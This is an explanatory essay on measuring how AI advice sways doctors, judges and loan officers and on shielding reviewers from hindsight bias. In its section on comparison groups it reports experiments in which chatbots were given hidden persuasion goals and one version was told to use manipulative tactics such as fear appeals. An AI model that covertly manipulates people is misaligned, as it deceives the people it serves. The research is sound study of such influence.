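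Showing the AI's advice first can also bias a doctor's judgment. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* examines how people weigh new evidence depending on whether it fits their earlier choice or a cue they were given. The doctor can therefore become attached to the AI's 80% as well as to her own 30%. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, AI summaries influenced people most when they saw them first, and often led to no revision when they had already read customer reviews. A hospital has to choose whether it prefers doctors to anchor on their own estimates or on the AI's. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctors, asking for their answers first could make decisions somewhat less accurate. In the veterinary study, the AI alone was right 94% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists.

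The same study also found that when radiologists who had answered first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion and found the AI less useful. Disagreement between two independent readers is a good reason to bring in a third, so a hospital that locks first answers should probably require a second opinion when the doctor and the AI differ widely, instead of leaving the choice to the doctor.

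### Keeping the two answers independent

Berger and colleagues go further by never showing the first person the AI's answer. If the person and the AI independently agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without advice. Averaged over the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was still better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons.

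The second person corrects errors that the first would have kept. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people adopted correct advice that contradicted them. In at least two of the datasets, on faked videos and criminal rearrests, people had given their own answer before seeing the advice, so some of their reluctance to change it may come from the attachment to a first answer that critics of locked entries worry about. When the AI was wrong, the second person did worse, rejecting its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

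The comparison gives the independent method an advantage by bringing in another person for between a fifth and a half of all cases. Some of the gain may come from that extra person, whom an advised doctor could also consult. The researchers also calculated the results by pairing answers that people had already given, so they haven't shown that a busy hospital would get the same benefit. A second person added little where people were barely better than chance, as in spotting fake hotel reviews.

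Independence, though, can let a reviewer tell that the AI changed the outcome without working out whether it changed anyone's mind, an advantage that accuracy figures don't capture. Suppose the doctor's threshold for a transfer is 50%. She estimates 30% and would keep the patient, but the AI estimates 80%, so the case goes to a second doctor, who decides on a transfer. If the hospital would otherwise have let the first doctor decide alone, the AI changed the outcome by triggering the second reading. When a doctor instead locks in a first answer and then sees the advice, the reviewer learns how far her estimate moved, but it might have moved partway without the advice.

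### Entries that nobody thought about

A doctor with a long queue may type 50% on every scan just to reach the AI's estimate. The reviewer would then have a precise number for a judgment the doctor never made. Default answers can make this worse. In the veterinary study, every answer started at "0%" and "no", so a radiologist who hadn't considered a finding left the same entry as one who had ruled it out. Fields should start empty, and a doctor who has no opinion should be able to say so.

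A hospital can detect some token entries by checking whether doctors' first answers are informative. If a doctor's first estimates of the chance of a bleed average 50% both for patients who had one and for those who didn't, she is either guessing or not trying. Her estimates might also look too accurate, for example because she tries to predict what the AI will say. She has a motive to do so, because mock jurors judged radiologists harshly for contradicting a correct AI, although they were more lenient when the radiologist had first read the scan without it.

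Better incentives may help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance partly to how people are rewarded, and in an experiment with 180 participants, a different reward scheme reduced it significantly. A hospital could give doctors a reason to take their first estimates seriously by privately telling them how accurate those estimates were. If it punished every first answer that turned out wrong, doctors would soon start writing 50% to avoid committing to an answer.

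### When there is no clear "before"

The procedure assumes that advice arrives all at once. In a conversation with a chatbot, the doctor might ask what could cause a bright patch, learn about two kinds of artifact, mention that the patient takes blood thinners, and only then hear that a bleed is likely. By then she has been taking in advice for several minutes. In a simpler version of this problem, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants read the predictions of several AIs in turn and answered again only after the last one, so their two answers can't show which AI changed their minds.

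The best time for the doctor to write down her estimate and what she hopes to find out is before she sends the chatbot her first message. She can update the estimate if the chatbot recommends a course of action and again when she decides. If she didn't write anything down beforehand, her opening question is the next best evidence of her initial view. Asking "Could this patch be an artifact?" suggests that she already had that explanation in mind, though not how likely she thought it was.

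A doctor's memory is a poor guide to when she changed her mind. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, then tried to recall those estimates once they knew the outcome. They remembered the pattern of changes in their estimates well but placed it too early. A doctor with the same tendency might believe she changed her mind before the chatbot's recommendation when she changed it afterward.

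Written work is even harder to assess because a report has no single answer to compare. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures based on how closely a person's text resembles the AI's. These measures can find influence where there was none, since two people often describe the same scan in the same words. They can also miss it, since in the autocomplete experiments even people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions shifted their opinions. A doctor could save a two-line conclusion before asking for a draft, which would at least show whether the conclusion changed.

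### When the AI has already chosen the evidence

An AI can influence the doctor before it gives any advice. It may have moved the scan to the top of her list because it detected a possible bleed, or written the summary of the patient's history that she reads first. Suppose she would have estimated 20% from the original notes but enters 30% after reading an AI summary that stresses a recent fall. The locked record will show only the 30-point change from 30% to 60%, not the 10 points the summary had already added.

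*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how much seeing an AI's output first can affect people's answers. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its leading answers did much better than unaided people when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did no better than unaided people and adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers were about as accurate as unaided people in both cases, so they avoided the AI's errors but also missed its help.

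Under linear sequential unmasking, the doctor would see the original scan and notes first, then the AI's summary, then its estimate. This is often impractical because people use AI summaries to avoid reading everything. In those cases, the software should record which material the AI had selected or written before the doctor's first entry, so that nobody mistakes that entry for an unaided opinion.

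Repeated use of an AI can also change the answers people give before they see its advice, as von Felten and colleagues noticed with their diagnostic tool. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a study of word puzzles with 290 participants. People who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, although their overall accuracy didn't change. With plain recommendations, the amount of evidence they needed also fell as they went on. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who received plain recommendations. The doctor's 30% may therefore reflect months of working with the system. Some of that influence is learning that a hospital would want her to keep, but you can't tell it from a bad habit using the record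 of one case.

### The smallest useful record

The doctor needs to type very little, because the software can fill in the rest.

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, with confidence if it isn't a probability | 30% at 14:01 | Doctor, with the time added by the software |
| Main reason, and a reason it could be wrong | "Likely artifact, could be early blood" | Doctor |
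| What the AI had already done | Moved the scan up the list | Software |
| Advice and model version | 80%, version 4.2 | Software |
| Final answer, and a reason if it changed | 60%, "patch visible on two slices" | Doctor |

If even this is too much, the first answer is the field to keep.

Recording a judgment first is most worthwhile when a mistake could do serious harm, someone may later challenge the decision, and the decider can form an opinion without the AI. Diagnoses, parole decisions and rejected benefit claims often meet these conditions, but sorting email and responding to an alarm that a nurse must act on within seconds do not. Making the record can also take time. The veterinary radiologists took no longer on average, but an extra 15 seconds on each of 80 scans would take up 20 minutes of a doctor's shift.

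A hospital can save some of that time by recording first answers for only some cases, but it has to choose those cases at random or by features it knows before the AI runs, such as the type of scan. If it asked for a first answer only when the AI had found something, doctors would soon realize what the request meant and would know about the finding before they answered. Recording a random tenth would cut the 20 minutes to two and still show how the department as a whole uses the AI, but nine out of ten disputed decisions would have no first answer on file.

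## Comparing decisions made with and without the AI

With a locked first answer, a reviewer knows that the doctor moved from 30% to 60%, but not how much of that movement the AI caused, because she also looked at the scan a second time. To find out, a hospital has to compare decisions its doctors made with the AI's advice to similar decisions they made without it. This works well for a whole department, but for one disputed decision it usually gives only a range for the AI's effect.

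### Changing one's mind without advice

In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. People who saw a machine's estimate during the review were more likely to change their answers than people who simply went over them one by one. Without this comparison group, the researchers might have credited the machine with every revision, including any that people would have made anyway.

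Experts also judge the same case differently at different times. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, and the two sets of assessments correlated at only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. New evidence can also arrive between the doctor's two answers. If a nurse reports that the patient has become drowsy, the doctor will raise her estimate whatever the AI's reading was.

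### Two possible decisions in every case

Statisticians describe influence by giving each case two potential outcomes, only one of which will happen:

D(1) = the decision with the AI's advice

D(0) = the decision without it

influence in one case = D(1) − D(0)

For the doctor's estimate, the influence is 60 − 40 = 20 points. A yes-or-no decision counts as 1 for a transfer and 0 for no transfer, so the influence is 1 if the AI caused a transfer, −1 if it prevented one and 0 if it made no difference. Nobody can observe both decisions in the same case, so nobody can calculate this difference directly. But the average influence is the average of D(1) minus the average of D(0), and a hospital can estimate those two averages from different patients.

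To measure how much the AI changes decisions, a hospital has to let chance decide which cases get the advice. Suppose the software shows the AI's estimate for a random 500 of 1,000 scans and withholds it for the rest. The two halves should contain about equally sick patients and equally good doctors. Second looks and news from nurses will affect both halves alike. If doctors transfer 60% of patients in the first half and 40% in the second, the AI raised the transfer rate by about 20 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 14 and 26 points. With only 50 scans in each half, it could be anywhere from 1 to 39. If doctors chose when to consult the AI, the comparison could mislead, because they would probably consult it on the harder scans.

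The hospital could also delay the advice instead of withholding it. Every doctor enters a first answer for each scan, then a second. For a random half of the scans, the doctor gives the second answer before seeing the AI's estimate, and for the other half, after seeing it. Comparing the second answers separates the AI's effect from the effect of looking again, and every patient still gets the benefit of the advice. But a doctor who knows the AI's estimate is coming may not look very hard the second time.

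### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers have run such trials in American courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to go free before trial or may sign a promise to return, called a signature bond. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which clerks gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only when the case number was even. The first 1,891 cases were split almost equally between the two groups, and the judge granted 705 signature bonds with the printout and 705 without it.

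A reader could easily conclude that the judge ignored the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the algorithm's recommendations, which were available for every case, including those where the judge never saw them. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge had no printout | Cash bail when the judge had it |
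|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

With the printout, the judge was more lenient where the algorithm recommended leniency and stricter where it recommended bail. The overall bail rate hardly changed because these shifts almost canceled out, but the judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often. An auditor who compares decisions made with and without an AI should therefore group them by what the AI recommended.

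In Utah, the same scores had a clear overall effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges released about 18% of people without cash bail when they didn't have the scores and 24% when they did. Utah's judges were generally harsher than the recommendations, so the scores had more room to make them lenient. A hospital likewise can't assume that an AI will influence its doctors as much as it influenced doctors elsewhere.

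### From an average to a single case

Suppose a bank runs a large randomized trial and finds that its loan officers approve 60% of applicants with an AI's advice and 40% without it. One of the loans approved with the AI's advice defaults, and a reviewer wants to know whether the officer would have approved it without the advice.

Out of every 100 applicants, some would get a loan either way, some only with the AI, some only without it, and some not at all. The trial fixes two sums:

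approved either way + approved only with the AI = 60

approved either way + approved only without the AI = 40

Subtracting the second from the first gives

approved only with the AI = 20 + approved only without the AI

The last group can't be smaller than zero, so at least 20 of the 60 approvals made with the AI, or a third, would not have happened without it. The people approved only with the AI belong both to the 60 whom officers approve with it and to the 60 whom they refuse without it. These could be the same 60 people, so the AI could have caused as many as all 60 approvals. The table shows three of the possibilities.

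| Out of 100 applicants | The AI never costs anyone a loan | It sometimes does | It reverses every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Approved only with the AI | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Approved only without the AI | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Refused either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Share of approvals with the AI that it caused | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The last column is hard to believe, but more applicants wouldn't rule it out, because every column produces the same 60% and 40%. If p₁ is the approval rate with the AI and p₀ the rate without it, the limits are

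at least 1 − p₀/p₁ (or 0, if this is negative)

at most (1 − p₀)/p₁ (or 1, if this is larger)

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) derives the same limits and describes them as the best possible without more information or assumptions.

Civil courts often ask whether something more likely than not caused a harm, and a range from 33% to 100% doesn't answer that. When the first rate is less than double the second, a court can't be sure that the probability is above 50%, but *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against concluding that it must be below 50%. If both approval rates were 50%, the AI's average influence would be zero, yet the probability could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

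More detail can narrow the range. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have strong files and half have weak ones.

| Applicants | Approved with the AI | Approved without it | Share of approvals with the AI that it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 40% | 33% to 100% |
| Strong files | 90% | 70% | 22% to 33% |
| Weak files | 30% | 10% | 67% to 100% |

The officer would probably have approved the loan without the AI if the applicant had a strong file, but the AI probably made the difference if the file was weak. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (2012) shows how to use this kind of information to tighten the limits on the probability of causation. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) also uses information about the steps between cause and effect, which here might include whether the officer opened the AI's explanation.

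If we assume that the AI never causes an officer to refuse a loan they would otherwise have approved, the range narrows to a single figure, and the share is exactly one third, as in the first column of the earlier table. This assumption is implausible for an AI that recommends refusals as well as approvals. It is more plausible if the reviewer looks only at applicants whom the AI recommended approving, though an officer who distrusts the AI might still refuse someone because of its recommendation.

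Reviewers can also combine a trial with records of what people do when they are free to choose. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives an invented example in which a drug's manufacturer points to a trial where the drug raised the death rate only slightly. Combining that trial with data on patients who chose for themselves implies that none of those who took the drug would have died without it, so it caused every death among them. The numbers are contrived to give a clean answer, but a bank could similarly combine its trial with records of when officers chose to consult the AI.

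Even a narrow range applies to a typical approval, but the reviewer is examining a loan that defaulted. In the first column, the AI caused 20 of the 60 approvals. If 20% of those 20 loans default and 5% of the other 40 do, four of the six defaults will be on loans approved because of the AI. The AI then caused a third of all approvals but two-thirds of those that ended in default. A reviewer who applies the one-third figure to a failed loan could therefore badly underestimate the chance that the AI caused its approval.

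Showing that the AI caused the decision also does not establish blame, because the officer may have had good reason to follow it. The same range limits what a regulator can prove about one person under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because the ban depends on what that person would otherwise have decided.

### Choosing what to compare the AI with

People without the AI might get no advice, ask a colleague or read a leaflet. The AI's measured influence depends on which of these the comparison group does.

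*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with an AI that argued for giving undocumented immigrants access to cheaper college tuition, to watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, or to watch an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.349. The chatbot therefore had a clear influence compared with no persuasion, but hardly more than the teacher had. Similarly, if the doctor would otherwise have asked a colleague who also suspected a bleed, the AI may have made little difference to her decision, even if it changed her view a lot.

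The size of the effect also depends on when researchers measure it. Five weeks later, the chatbot's effect had fallen to 0.206 points among the 3,412 people who answered again. In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers asked for people's opinions before and after, but calculated the effect by comparing final opinions with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation. One of the most persuasive models moved opinion by nearly 12 points out of 100. In a follow-up with an earlier version of that model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. A person who tells an interviewer a month after a decision that she finds the AI's argument unconvincing may have found it convincing when she decided.

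*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments that measured both what people believed and what they did. The experiments included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some then talked with an AI that had a hidden goal of persuading them toward one side, while others read flip cards that favored one side. Afterwards, all participants gave their view again and could commit part of their bonus to it, for example by donating to a campaign.

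The researchers told one version of the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. They gave the other version the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people. The table shows results for the second version, calculated from the researchers' counts. The "changed sides" columns cover only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Topic | Changed sides after the AI | Changed sides after the cards | Put money behind their view after the AI | Put money behind it after the cards |
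|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 46% | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 62% | 35% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | 41% | 46% | 10% | 10% |

A before-and-after record of the health conversations would show that the AI won over 41% of the people who had disagreed with it, but the cards did at least as well. In finance, the formula for the lower limit gives 1 − 35/62, so at least 44% of the people who changed sides after talking with the AI would not have done so after reading the cards. On public policy, the AI changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference in donations could easily be due to chance. Because the cards were one-sided too, all these comparisons probably understate the AI's influence relative to reading nothing.

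Manipulative tactics were a poor guide to influence. When told to manipulate, the AI used such tactics in about 30% of its messages on public policy, compared with 9% for the other version, but the two versions changed people's minds at similar rates. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. A reviewer who finds a frightening sentence in a chat log therefore can't assume that it changed the person's mind.

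Sometimes the rates differ enough to let us infer more about individuals. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 233 people considered financial or emotional problems with an AI assistant. On the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with a manipulative assistant and in 13% with a neutral one. At least about 70% of the harmful switches with the manipulative assistant would therefore not have happened with the neutral one. The sample is small, so the true minimum could be much lower.

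### Is it ethical to withhold the advice?

A hospital that hides an AI's estimate from half of its doctors may deny some patients a correct diagnosis. This objection is strong once the hospital knows that the AI helps, but until then, showing the advice to everyone is also risky. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm's recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy, so withholding them in odd-numbered cases probably did little harm. If an AI is already known to help, a hospital can delay its advice for a few minutes, or replace it with a second doctor's reading in the comparison group.

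Experiments on harmful influence expose people to something that might hurt them. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and supplements in their experiments and told participants the truth at the end. This protected participants, but people may be easier to persuade when they have only a small bonus to lose.

### Carry-over from earlier use

A doctor working without the AI may still be applying what she learned from it earlier. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), people acted as hiring managers and chose between pairs of candidates. They made 20 choices alone, then 20 with an AI that always recommended the same gender when a pair included a man and a woman, then 20 more alone. Participants followed the AI's recommendations about 70% of the time when the candidates had similar qualifications. Only 8 of 294 noticed the bias.

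In the last 20 choices, people who had seen only the AI's recommendations leaned towards the sex it had favored, while people who had also seen explanations, such as which score would have changed the recommendation, leaned the other way. This result comes from only 130 participants, because the researchers used just the choices between equally qualified candidates. No group worked entirely without an AI, so practice could account for some of the change between the first and last phases. Practice can't easily explain why the groups moved in different directions, since participants were randomly assigned to different AIs.

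A comparison can understate the AI's influence if using it has also changed how doctors decide without it. Suppose doctors who had never used the AI would transfer 40% of patients, and doctors with its advice transfer 60%. If months of use have raised the transfer rate on unaided scans to 45%, a trial that withholds advice scan by scan will show an influence of 15 percentage points instead of 20. The 15-point difference is a fair measure of what the advice adds on a given day, which is what a reviewer of one decision needs, but a regulator who wants to know how the AI has changed medical practice needs the full 20-point difference.

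In the published version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues explicitly assume that seeing the algorithm's advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in later ones. They analyzed only each person's first arrest to make this more plausible, but the judge could still have learned from other people's cases. A hospital could avoid most of this carry-over by assigning whole departments to work with or without the AI. It would need many departments, because any two could differ for reasons unrelated to the AI.

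### Finding people who will work without AI

A comparison group gets harder to find as more people come to depend on AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. The developers listed their upcoming tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

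The missing tasks were probably those where AI would have saved the most time. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore considers its results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

A hospital that asked for volunteers to read scans unaided would have a similar problem, since the doctors who rely most on the AI would be the least likely to volunteer. It could instead withhold or delay the advice on a small random share of routine scans from the day it installs the system. At 5% of 20,000 scans a year, it would have 1,000 unaided readings to compare with the rest, and its doctors would keep practicing without the AI. If it waits ten years, some of its doctors will have trained with the AI from the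 start. Their decisions "without the AI" could then mean the ones they would make if the software failed that morning, or the ones they would make if they had learned to read scans on their own, and a trial can measure only the first.

### Short experiments and long use

The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and participants had no history with the AI and nothing at stake in their answers. Google DeepMind cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that behavior in its controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world. A doctor who uses the same system for months may come to trust it more than any participant did, or may learn which of its warnings to ignore. She also gets new advice every day, whereas the effect of a single conversation fades within weeks.

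Field trials come closer to such use. The one in Dane County involved a real judge and real defendants and assigned cases for about 30 months. But its first published results covered only the first 12 months of cases, and an AI developer might replace its model several times before a 30-month trial ended.

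## Fixing the reviewer's standards before the result is known

Locked first answers and randomized comparisons give a reviewer better evidence, but he still has to judge it, and he usually begins by learning that something went wrong. A promise to be fair isn't much protection, because people predict their own reactions poorly, as did the Trump supporters who said they wouldn't vote for him if he were found guilty. It is safer to control what the reviewer knows when he forms his opinion and to have him commit to his standards before he hears how the case ended.

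### Hiding the result

The most direct remedy is to show the reviewer the file as it stood when the doctor decided. Someone who won't judge the case removes everything dated after 14:09, such as the follow-up scan and the family's complaint. The reviewer rates the decision, signs the rating and only then learns whether the patient had a bleed.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, showed that the severity of an outcome can sway experienced professionals. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had injured a patient. They also wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary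 injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. Every reviewer knew that the patient had been injured, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the same care without knowing any outcome.

Asking reviewers to focus on how the doctor reached her decision doesn't solve the problem. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, with 5 or below counting as insufficient. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Most of the supervisors' written comments were about the trainee's process, so a reader might not have suspected that the outcome affected the score.

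Telling people to ignore the result has worked in at least one study. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (2025), asked 52 psychology students and 49 forensic professionals to rate how likely a released prisoner had been to reoffend. Students who learned that he later committed a violent crime gave higher ratings, unless the researchers also told them to disregard the crime because nobody could have known about it at the time. The professionals showed no significant bias even without the instruction. But each condition had only 13 to 22 people, and a similar instruction hardly helped in Fischhoff's 1975 experiments. Hiding the result is more dependable because the reviewer doesn't have to ignore something he already knows.

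### What blinded radiologists saw

In one American lawsuit over a scan of the spine, all four of the plaintiff's expert witnesses said that a competent radiologist would have reported signs of instability. For *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) sent the scan and five others to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the patient's outcome or the lawsuit. According to HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions*, 19 of them reported a fracture, one of the three findings that the witnesses had considered critical, and none reported either of the other two. Thirty of the 31 found everything in another scan, from a major trauma case that had not led to a lawsuit, so carelessness alone doesn't explain what they missed.

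This was only one disputed scan, and the witnesses differed from the other radiologists not only in knowing the result but also in testifying for one side. Robertson and Yokum, in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, describe a remedy for bias toward one side. An intermediary chooses and pays the expert, who never learns which side asked for the opinion. A hospital could likewise keep a reviewer from knowing whether the patient's lawyer, the hospital or the AI's vendor had requested the review. It would also have to hide the result, because a reviewer who doesn't know who requested the review could still know that the patient died.

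Blinded readings also let a reviewer count what other doctors would decide instead of guessing. The hospital could send the scan to 40 of the doctor's colleagues, show the AI's estimate of 80% to a random 20 of them, and ask everyone whether they would transfer the patient. Suppose 14 of the 20 who see the estimate would transfer the patient, compared with 8 of the other 20. This is evidence about the AI's influence on decisions about this scan, which a department-wide average can't provide. The evidence is weak, because chance could produce much of the gap with so few readers and none of the 40 is the doctor under review. But it is better than one expert's confident guess about what she would have done without the AI.

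### Mixing the failures with successes

Removing the result from a file doesn't hide it if the reviewer knows that his committee only sees cases that ended badly. He will assume there was an error and look for it. *Unbiased Review of Digital Diagnostic Images in Practice* gives an extreme example from breast screening. A radiologist re-read the earlier mammograms of 20 women who had since developed cancer. When the mammograms had no identifying details and were mixed with normal ones, the radiologist reported something suspicious in 3 of the 20. When the same mammograms were presented with clinical information and without the normal ones, the radiologist reported something suspicious in 17.

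Some of the 14 extra findings may have been real signs of cancer that anyone could see once they knew to look. But the first radiologist to read those mammograms had no such hint, so the mixed reading is a fairer test of what she could have seen. A hint can also lead radiologists to report signs that aren't there. Littlefair's *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* compared radiologists' normal readings with an "expert witness read", in which they had more clinical information. In the second reading, they located more of the real nodules but also raised more false alarms within the part of the lung in question.

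A hospital can hide the review itself by slipping old cases into the day's work. *Unbiased Review of Digital Diagnostic Images in Practice* describes software that put fictitious patient names on seven chest X-rays with known nodules and added the images to the evening workloads of six radiologists. None of the six reported noticing. Another 20 radiologists and IT staff, asked to pick out the planted cases, did no better than chance. The researchers found no sign that the mock reports had interfered with anyone's care. However, doctors spend time on fictitious patients while real ones wait, and they may resent secret tests.

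Sometimes nobody can hide the result from the reviewer. Every qualified investigator of the Minab strike would have known that the missile hit a school, and in a small hospital the whole department may have heard about the patient. Real files also contain more detail than the short summaries used in experiments. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* suggests that clinicians who know the outcome was bad may search a fuller file for confirmation, such as an odd feature on a heart tracing that meant little at the time. If so, experiments with summaries understate the problem.

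Hiding the result permanently would also discard useful evidence, since a bad result is a reason to doubt a record that the reviewer can't fully trust. The reviewer should therefore learn the result after signing his rating and be free to add a second rating with a reason. Finding out that a note dates from the next morning is a good reason, but the patient's death is not.

### Deciding what counts before opening the file

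A reviewer who can't avoid knowing the result can still avoid choosing his criteria to fit it. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published experiments on how people fit hiring criteria to the applicant they prefer. Participants assessed applicants for jobs such as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated. Participants decided that the job required whichever strength the man had, though they didn't rate men as more streetwise or better educated than women. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

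Reviewers can shift their criteria in the same way. They can fault a doctor for not using independent judgment if she follows an AI that is wrong, and for not heeding a warning if she overrules one that is right. Fischhoff's students similarly gave more weight to whichever facts fitted the ending they had read. A hospital could prevent this by adopting a rule before any incident. For example, a doctor whose estimate differs from the AI's by 30 points or more must reopen the scan, examine the area the AI marked and, if she still disagrees, ask a colleague. The doctor who estimated a 30% chance of a bleed when the AI estimated 80% would have to take these steps whether or not the patient turned out to have one.

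The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for hiding the result. Assessing a job applicant is a different task from reviewing a medical decision, and replication researchers have singled out gender discrimination in hiring as a finding to re-examine. Vague criteria such as "exercised appropriate care" also fail, because they leave the reviewer as free as before. But precise rules can't cover every case. A doctor whose patient is rapidly losing consciousness might be right to skip consulting the colleague, and the rule should let her record why.

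### Imagining how the case could have ended differently

Psychologists have often recommended that people counter hindsight bias by thinking of reasons why things might have turned out otherwise. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports that, in earlier experiments, this could reduce the bias but didn't eliminate it. The paper's own experiments suggest that a reviewer can also try to think of too many reasons.

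In the second experiment, 79 students read Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated how likely one side's victory had been. Some weren't told who had won. The others were told but had to answer as if they hadn't been, and some of them first listed ways the other side could have won.

| What students did | Average probability for the actual or possible winner |
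|---|---|
| Read no ending | 48% |
| Read the ending | 58% |
| Read the ending, then tried to list 2 ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Read the ending, then tried to list 10 | 68% |

Students who had to list ten other ways the war could have gone found it hard and listed about nine on average. They were more convinced that the actual result had been likely than students who had listed none. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation with experiments about a football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 alternatives increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

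The benefit of listing two alternatives is less certain than the harm of listing ten, because the fall from 58% to 54% was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, listing two takes a reviewer a few minutes, and for an ambiguous scan he can probably think of them easily, for example that the patch was an artifact or an old calcification. A form that requires ten would be worse than no form. A conscientious reviewer might create the same problem for himself by searching until he runs out of ideas.

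### Writing the incident report

Most people who later judge a case will read someone's account of it rather than the original file, and that account can pass hindsight bias on to them. *Debiasing media articles* (Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer, 2021) notes that written work such as Wikipedia articles can contain hindsight bias, and that reading such work can increase the reader's own.

Researchers asked 164 people to write an article about a dam, using several newspaper reports. Some participants knew that the dam had later collapsed. Ten coders, who didn't know which condition each writer had been in, rated how strongly the articles suggested a coming disaster. Strategies against hindsight bias reduced the bias in both the writers and their articles when writers received them before writing, but had no effect when writers received them afterwards and used them to revise.

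Many organizations instead have an investigator draft the report and then ask a colleague or lawyer to check it for fairness. By then the draft may say that the doctor "dismissed a bright patch", and softening the verb to "discounted" still leaves the patch as the central fact. The result also determines what the investigator leaves out, such as the other three features the doctor considered, and an editor can't restore details he doesn't know are missing.

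A hospital could divide the work between two people. The first writes the history up to the decision, using only records made at the time and without knowing what happened next. The second adds the result in a separate chapter and may correct the first part only by citing a document. The first part would then include the doctor's own words, "30% at 14:01, likely artifact, could be early blood". Nobody in the dam experiment tried this division, but it follows the same principle of dealing with hindsight before the writing starts.

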